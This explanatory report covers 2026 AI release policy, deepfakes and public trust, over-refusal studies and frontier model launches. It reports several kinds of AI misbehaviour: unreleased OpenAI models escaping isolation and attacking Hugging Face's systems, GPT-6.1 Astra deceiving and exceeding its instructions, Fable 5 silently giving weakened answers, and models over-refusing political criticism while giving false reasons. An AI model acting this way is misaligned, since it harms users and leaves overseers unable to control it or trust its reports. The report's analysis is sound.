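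Marks that identify AI-generated images help only if the image generator adds them and someone checks for them. A person who downloads a model can run it with software that adds no mark, so the absence of a mark doesn't show that a picture is real. If the strongest image generator were an open-weight model, more of the most convincing fakes would be unmarked.

Asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to check whether media is AI-generated. According to Ahmed, most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

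Labels may also have less effect than people expect, even when readers see them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. People may reasonably accept a good argument from a machine, but a label identifying the source doesn't show them whether the argument's facts are true.

Signed information about a picture's origin may be more useful for genuine pictures. A news agency that can show where its photograph came from can better counter the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made.

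Reliable information helps too. Before the midterms, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to live vote counts from the Associated Press and to registration and polling details that the non-profit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Election officials also need more money, more expertise and better coordination with AI companies, according to research presented at a meeting described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

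Official data can correct a false polling date, but it can't show whether a new accusation against a candidate is true. In the first hours after the accusation appears, a chatbot that doesn't know either can still tell the user that it has found no reliable report.

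## What would it do to public trust?

Public trust in evidence, in AI products and in the people in charge of them can rise or fall separately. After the release of a stronger model with fewer restrictions, people might trust the product more because it refuses less often, but trust videos less because more of the fakes are convincing. A voter who sees a video that appears to show a mayor taking a bribe has to decide whether to believe the video and whether to believe a chatbot's answer about it. The voter may also wonder whether the company behind the chatbot, and the government that oversees the company, are doing their jobs.

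### Calling real evidence fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a liar gains by calling real evidence fake. The lie becomes more believable as people learn how good fakes are, so releasing a stronger model could increase the dividend even if nobody used it to make a fake. In an August 2023 YouGov poll, 85% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes. Goldstein and Lohn (2024) argue in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* that public awareness of deepfakes could give politicians a reason to lie about real recordings.

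*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested whether such lies work, with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is medium-sized for this kind of research.

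| The politician's false claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.21 | No clear effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read only a written report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

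Blaming misinformation worked better than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the dividend may therefore be what politicians have always gained by denying things, which better AI would not necessarily increase.

The lie mostly failed when the evidence was on video, but these experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the lie had a clear effect only in the later one. Schiff and colleagues also note that the later experiment came just after an election, when people may have been readier to side with their party.

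In a more recent experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a dividend for video. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the false claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

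That gap probably exaggerates what the lie achieved, because an apology confirms that the politician did something wrong and the experiment had no group that saw the politician stay silent. Only about a sixth of the gap arose because participants thought the video was manipulated. The experiment also took place in early 2024, and participants were judging foreign politicians they hardly knew.

Outside the laboratory, falsely calling a real recording AI-made can fail badly. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two others was AI-made, although investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed belief. Popular replies on X are a poor sample of public opinion, and many of these people already disliked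 Ardol.

Their most common reason was that AI could not have made the recording. One person pointed out that two voices overlapped, which was too difficult for AI at the time. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it becomes less useful with each improvement in voice generation. Releasing a much stronger generator to the public could help the next politician in Ardol's position, even if the generator had restrictions, because few people know exactly what a model will refuse to make.

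If viewers think any video could be fake, an honest person can't settle their doubts by posting another one. *Liar's dividend*, an encyclopedia article, cites a March 2026 New York Times report about a "proof of life" video that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted while AI was making people doubt what was real.

Doubt also gives the victims of deepfakes only partial protection. In tests of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in 2021, fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*).

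### Do warnings make people doubt true news?

A developer or government that releases a powerful image generator might want to warn the public about fakes. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using AI to create political disinformation, another watched one about using it to make art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether each of eight news items, four real and four AI-made, showed an event that had happened.

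The disinformation warning raised the odds that people would call an item fake by about 16%, which would turn a rate of 50% into about 54%. People became more likely to call both true and false news fake, so they got no better at telling them apart. The effect was small, and a second analysis of each person's overall tendency to answer "fake" found no significant difference between the groups.

More specific advice may avoid this problem. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short, targeted tips helped people detect fake images without making them distrust real ones. The Canadian video warned people about a danger but gave no advice on spotting it. However, tips about visible flaws stop working once a better model no longer produces those flaws.

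A much larger experiment also found that awareness of fakes lowers trust. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in early 2025 to give 17,199 of its readers one of two picture quizzes. One asked which photographs were AI-made, and the other asked where photographs had been taken. Readers got only 28% of the AI questions right, barely better than guessing among the four possible answers.

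The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in news sources, including the newspaper that ran it, but by only about 0.05 standard deviations. These readers already trusted the newspaper highly, at 2.9 out of 3, and most were subscribers, so people who seldom read a newspaper might react differently.

### What people think of AI and those in charge

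Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. More expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative (40%) than positive (16%).

Yet the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) ran both surveys, but in 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. In the 2026 survey, 28% of adults said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots made them less informed. But 71% thought greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Many people evidently find chatbots useful without trusting the technology or the industry behind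 them.

The survey also asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the percentage who answered "not too much" or "none". Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
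| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

After the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Republicans became more confident in the government and Democrats became much less confident. These large changes partly cancel out in the overall figures. Opinions of AI regulation may therefore depend as much on who is president as on what regulators do. If a release went wrong, many people would probably judge the government's response according to their party.

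Another poll, by The Economist and YouGov in May, found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. In the same poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls used different samples and wording, so the rise from 63% to 71% is not evidence of a trend.

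Neither poll measures how a particular release changed trust. Both came before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and many other events took place between Pew's two surveys. It would be better to ask the same people the same questions shortly before and after a launch, and compare them with people who had heard little about it.

### The safeguards that Anthropic hid

Restricting a model can also reduce trust in its developer, as Anthropic found within two days of launching Fable 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to a weaker model. The announcement did not mention that Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened help, without notice, to users who asked about building cutting-edge AI.

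Anthropic had described this restriction in the model's public system card, but someone reading an answer couldn't tell whether the restriction had affected it. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them it won't.

On 11 June Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that users would now learn when the company had rejected or downgraded a request. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

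The hidden safeguard affected very little traffic, but it gave people a reason to doubt many more answers. Suppose that 30 of every 100,000 answers are deliberately weakened and another 3,000 are poor because the model makes ordinary mistakes. Only about 1% of the bad answers were weakened on purpose, but a user who gets any of the 3,030 can suspect that Anthropic spoiled it. Similarly, a few fake videos can make people doubt many real ones.

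Disclosure also matters for practical reasons. A programmer who doesn't know that a model is giving weaker answers than it could may waste a week on bad advice instead of using another tool. A researcher who tested Fable 5's skill at building AI could have published a score that was too low, which others might have used to judge how dangerous the model was.

Secrecy has one security advantage, because a visible block shows people which wording to change. That is a stronger argument for keeping a classifier's exact rules private than for hiding from users that it has acted.

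Fewer restrictions would give a developer fewer reasons to weaken a model's answers, but they wouldn't guarantee that the answers were honest. People who used an altered copy of an open-weight model would have to trust whoever supplied it.

The day after the apology, the US government issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July and the commerce secretary said the government had helped to "analyze and approve" it. Official approval could reassure people who trust the government, but others cannot easily check the decision while the US testing framework is unpublished.

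### Would people turn against AI or adapt?

Some people predict that one visible disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals, would turn the public against AI. Others expect people to adapt to stronger models, as they adapted to edited photographs by paying more attention to who published a picture.

The surveys give the first prediction some support. Many more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly, so a disaster would confirm their fears. Using AI has not clearly made people like it more, either. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over.

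The Grok scandal is a weak test of this prediction. Pew ran its 2026 survey about a month after X restricted the chatbot's sexual images, and 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies, the same share as in 2024. Confidence may have fallen in January and recovered, or risen before the scandal and then fallen back. Images that humiliated strangers may also affect the public less than an attack that killed people. Still, the result suggests that a widely reported scandal need not cause a lasting collapse in trust.

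The public might also demand much stricter AI laws after a disaster but keep using chatbots. Chatbot use grew by about half between Pew's two surveys, even though most people distrusted the companies.

The best evidence for adaptation is how the German newspaper's readers behaved after the quiz. Although they trusted the paper slightly less, they visited its site about 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, the share still subscribing was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain that a careful newspaper becomes more valuable when fakes spread, because other sources get worse faster. A smaller follow-up survey found that by February 2026 the quiz no longer affected concern about misinformation.

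This kind of adaptation depends on people having a source that can check pictures better than they can. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. In Sudan, where trust in the media is low, Mohamed found that people judged recordings largely by their opinion of the source and their political views. Even a good newspaper might lose its advantage if a new model's fakes fooled the newspaper's own experts.

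Adaptation also works better for some harms than for others. Voters can learn to wait for a second source before believing a video, but scepticism won't protect a patient from an attack on a hospital's computers. Trust after such an attack would depend more on how quickly the hospital recovered, and on whether the developer and the government had known about the danger and said so.

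## What do restrictions cost?

When a model refuses a harmless request, a protester may end up with a weaker leaflet, and a security tester may have to use a worse tool. Supporters of fewer restrictions argue that such losses add up in politics, security and science. They also object to the power that restrictions give to whoever sets them.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a July study by the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on what people may post. In March the Board sent seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI:

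- Two asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it.
- Two asked for a reasoned justification of violence against an authority and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

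Each prompt covered four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, with five repetitions. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response.

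The models refused 14% of requests to criticize authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.75 to 27. The models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of places.

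The table shows refusal rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Criticism, permissive places | Criticism, restrictive places | Violent content, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | Over 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | Over 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | Over 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | Over 97% |
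| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |

The Board sent every request from Australia, where this kind of criticism is legal. People in Brisbane might therefore get less help protesting against the Saudi government than against their own. Gemini 3 Pro even cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer about the Thai king.

Some of the explanations for refusals were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it would not criticise any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

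Using a flyer in Bangkok might put someone in prison. That is a good reason for a warning, but a refusal also stops people who are in no danger. The Board couldn't tell whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate rules or something else. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

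The study used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models instead of the chatbots that most people use. Developers have also released newer models since March.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of topics for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They gave each of eight models 64 lawful prompts on disputes such as transgender athletes in women's sport, reparations for slavery and the origin of COVID-19. They asked for arguments for a position in 24 of the prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

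Grok 4 answered all 64 requests, while Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 53%. Models were generally more likely to explain a view than to promote it. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered every request for arguments but 58% of the requests for posts.

Refusals had fallen since the think tank's February 2024 test. Anthropic's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The later test used more prompts, so the changes are approximate. The researchers also chose the topics themselves and submitted each prompt only once.

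Both studies show that over-refusal is real, but they also weaken the argument for removing all restrictions. Three companies reduced political refusals while still refusing help with weapons. Clearer rules would also help. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight companies had rules against hate speech, but none explained what legitimate aim those rules served.

### OpenAI's "intellectual freedom"

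In February 2025, OpenAI committed to looser rules on speech. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a new version of the public document that describes how its models should behave. The company said that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", and that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion. heise online's *Model Specs* was sceptical, and noted that the change suited a time when technology executives were trying to get close to President Trump.

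OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, shows what this means in practice:

| Subject | What the model should provide | What it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | A persuasive speech for a candidate, written for a general audience | A letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities, or posts aimed at one age group |
| Sex | Medical explanations and love stories that are not explicit | Erotica, except where the context makes it appropriate, and any sexual content involving minors |
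| Insults | A "roast" of a user who asks for one | Abuse that targets race, religion, disability or sexual orientation |
| Drugs | A general account of methamphetamine and its dangers | A recipe with quantities and temperatures, whatever the reason given |

The model may also translate or summarise most restricted material that a user supplies, as long as it adds nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and could use other tools to translate it, so the added risk is small.

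Changing a rule doesn't immediately change the model. In the Oversight Board's test, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests for flyers and limericks, although OpenAI's rules allow political content for a broad audience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind new rules.

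OpenAI has been less willing to loosen its rules on sex. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and admitted that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems (404 Media, *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*).

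Five months later OpenAI put its plan for an adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those groups, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products. An adult mode also depends on keeping children out. In December 2025 OpenAI had added separate rules for users aged 13 to 17, described in its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

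### Blocked defenders and scientists

When a model refuses to help with security work, a flaw can go unfixed. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's safety margin, which blocks some ordinary defensive work, would frustrate users. In June 2026 it accepted more false alarms to stop the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, but it did not say how many more.

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both reduced the number of harmless requests the classifiers block, but Anthropic gave only the percentage improvement for each, not how many they still block.

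Even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt long tasks. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, and a security audit takes 200 requests. The chance of at least one interruption is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A 55% reduction in the error rate, the improvement reported for Fable 5.2, would lower the rate to 0.45% and the chance of an interruption to about 59%.

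Scientists have had a similar experience with Fable's biology safeguards. A student revising for an exam may now never notice them, but a researcher designing a new drug is more likely both to need the stronger model and to trigger the classifier.

Anthropic replies that the extra blocking allowed it to offer the model's other abilities to the public. If the alternative was to keep the model private, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, then even a biologist whose research questions go to a weaker model gained something from the release. If a safer classifier with fewer false alarms was available, the blocking was a loss. The number of blocked requests does not show how large that loss was, because one block might waste five minutes and another might leave a hospital's software unrepaired.

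### Who gets trusted access?

A classifier assesses the content of a request, but who is making it often matters more. OpenAI's rules make no exception for a "good cause", so its models should refuse to supply new restricted material even for research that seems legitimate. Otherwise, anyone could get the material by claiming to be a researcher. Trusted access programmes address this by checking people's identity and purpose outside the conversation.

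Vetting works well for a large security company with a legal department and a known address, but less well for skilled people with no institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers, students and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Anthropic has widened its cybersecurity programme since the summer, but any programme that vets people will exclude some who would have used the model well.

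Restrictions based on nationality can also suddenly cut off a defender in another country who has passed every check. The US export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality immediately. After government approval on 26 June, it began restoring Mythos 5, starting with a set of American organisations. At the end of the month, it was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

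Admitting more people has its own risk, because each new account is another that a criminal could steal or a dishonest employee could misuse. Programmes can reduce that risk by giving newer members access to fewer of the model's abilities and monitoring them more closely. For example, a volunteer might get help finding flaws only in the project they maintain. This would serve many of the people now left out without giving them a general tool for attack.

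### Concentration of power

Restricting the strongest models also lets a few companies and governments decide who may use them, including which of their rivals. Those companies and governments can search for flaws that others can't find and do research that others can't do. Z.ai used this argument to defend publishing GLM-5.3, and critics raised it again when Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptography discoveries secret.

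Companies that restrict their models accept part of the argument against restrictions. OpenAI says it does not want AI's benefits or control to be "concentrated in the hands of a few". It also says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. But OpenAI still sets the rules users can't override and decides who gets its most capable cybersecurity models.

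The refusals a developer builds into its model can also limit speech in other companies' products, because many businesses build their customer-service tools, writing apps and search engines on the same few models. The Oversight Board warns that people who use those products may not know about the restrictions.

Publishing a model's weights spreads power less widely than it might seem, because large models are expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and giving people practical access to it. It estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 of graphics processors, or $300,000 at full precision, excluding servers and electricity. A large company or a government could afford that, but a university department might not be able to.

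Renting narrows the gap. Solaiman and colleagues list a price of $0.27 for a million tokens (pieces of words) sent to DeepSeek V3 through its developer's service, compared with $10 for GPT-4. If several companies host the same open-weight model, a customer refused by one can go to another. Outsiders can also study and alter the weights, which is central to Greenblatt's case for open release. So publication takes power away from the original developer, though most of that power goes to organisations with money and technical staff.

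The main reply is that no one can undo a harmful release of weights, but a developer can soon loosen restrictions that prove too strict.

That asymmetry is a good reason to wait if waiting will reveal whether the model is safe. Suppose an unrestricted model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month, but has a 10% chance of doing $100 billion more harm than good. Releasing it now would lose an average of $10 billion from that risk. If six months of testing would show whether the model is safe, the delay would cost $6 billion in lost benefits in the 90% of cases where it is. That averages $5.4 billion, which is less than $10 billion, so waiting is worthwhile. If the tests took a year, the average cost would be $10.8 billion and waiting would do more harm than good.

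A larger possible catastrophe would justify a longer wait. But the fact that a release can't be undone doesn't justify keeping a restriction indefinitely without testing whether it is still needed. Concentrated power can also be hard to reverse, since a company or government that has had the best model to itself for years may use that advantage to keep others out.

### Can a developer loosen some rules and keep others?

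The case for freer speech mostly does not conflict with the case for restricting access to dangerous skills. A developer can allow a flyer against a king and block a method for growing a virus, because the two have almost nothing in common. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, calls the emphasis on intellectual freedom in OpenAI's rules "pretty great".

The Oversight Board's results suggest that models can, in practice, allow political criticism while refusing violent requests, though imperfectly. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 4% of requests to criticise authorities in permissive places but more than 97% of the violent requests. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which never refused to write criticism, were also the most willing to write about violence. Some of what Gemini 3 Flash wrote was political theory, such as arguments for a right to revolution, so that willingness isn't evidence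 that either model would help someone build a weapon.

Harmful sexual content is harder to identify by subject alone. A story about two imaginary adults harms nobody, but making a sexual image from a classmate's photograph is the kind of abuse that Grok made easy. The developer has to know whether the person depicted is real and has consented, and whether the user is an adult.

Political persuasion raises a similar problem. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not tailor political arguments to a user's age and family, even if the user asks it to change their mind. Otherwise, anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate and get arguments tailored to that person. The rule prevents this, but it also keeps honest users from getting arguments tailored to their own circumstances.

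Restrictions most clearly fail to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones when the same answer is useful for both attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a security company that wants fake phishing emails to train its filters. A scammer could send the same emails to victims. The same problem arises with requests to search a program for flaws or study how a virus spreads, and no rule about subject matter will solve it. The developer has to block some legitimate work, accept some misuse or find out who is asking.

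Keeping some rules while loosening others also requires control over the model. On its own service, a developer can allow explicit fiction and still run a classifier for biological weapons. If it publishes the weights to give people more freedom of speech, someone can also remove the model's refusals to help with weapons.

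## How have developers decided what to release?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Survey respondents found GPT-2's text fairly credible, and researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but few people seemed to be doing so. Critics thought the delay had been wrong from the start. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear, and of making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. In August two graduate students from Brown University published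 their own version of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing.

The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right. GPT-2's text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, so the model might have done just as little harm if OpenAI had published everything in February. Critics raised the same suspicions in 2026, when developers began to hold back far more capable models.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

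Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive use. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that less careful developers would soon have similar models. The limited release would give Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others time to repair their software, and Anthropic would give them $100 million in usage credits.

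In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software engineer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. He still believed Anthropic, partly because of evidence from outside the company. Maintainers of Linux and curl had reported that AI-written bug reports, until recently mostly rubbish, were now often good. Willison also tracked down the fix for a 27-year-old flaw that an Anthropic researcher had described.

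When Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6. AISI's later tests and Mozilla's 271 repairs make it hard to argue that the claims of danger were mainly publicity.

Anthropic may also have kept Mythos Preview from the public partly because it was short of computers. The model cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5 later did, and Anthropic rationed even Fable 5 among its subscribers at launch. A shortage would not explain why Anthropic chose security teams to receive Mythos Preview.

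Axios noted that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. The main change was in the safeguards. Anthropic reported that its new classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside partner sent the model harmful one-message requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

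Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it could not sell its best model to most of its customers. It openly accepted overly broad blocking in return for an earlier release. At launch it blocked most of biology, for example, where it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that narrow blocking was enough, because Mythos 5 had predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, and had beaten specialised models without being trained for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

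### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced its own decision in August, after some of its unreleased models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. The models had got past the controls meant to isolate them, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in another model, Astra. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

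According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It launched Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

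The best evidence for the decision came from a test based on the Hugging Face accident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether they would cheat by attacking those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. Because the test resembled an accident OpenAI already knew about, it gives less assurance about new kinds of misbehaviour.

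OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

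Days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September, Anthropic too was moving to slow some of its internal research (Wright, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to look careful and to keep releasing products.

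### Abliteration

While OpenAI was adding safeguards to Astra, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, was selling a model without most of them. Abliteration launched its latest model, which is based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 31 August, about three days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and promotes the model for offensive hacking, agent testing and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

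Some customers want a model with fewer restrictions. Many of Fable 5's customers complained that it blocked harmless work, and security testers, who are hired to attack a client's network, need a tool that will help. Wright still calls it reckless to remove the safeguards entirely because a model refuses too often. The company's stated limits restrict two subjects, child sexual abuse and self-harm, and don't help establish whether a customer who wants hacking help is a security tester or intends to steal.

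Abliteration's critics also worry about imitators. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market in altered versions of leading models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance.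 Greater independence would have made the same faults more dangerous, because nobody would have been watching each step.

This was a failure of alignment, so vetting customers would not have solved it. Even if a trusted hospital had asked for something harmless, an agent could still have opened applications it had no permission to use.

OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible before its share sale, but shelving the model also showed investors that the company had spent money on something it couldn't sell. OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only 25 days before the decision and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

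### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the model's weights and so could not rely on monitoring or trusted access. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

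Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of the test that its model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained over its predecessor, or about 83%. Much of the remaining gain probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without spoiling the product. AISI later found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, so the filtering left it in the class that Anthropic had restricted.

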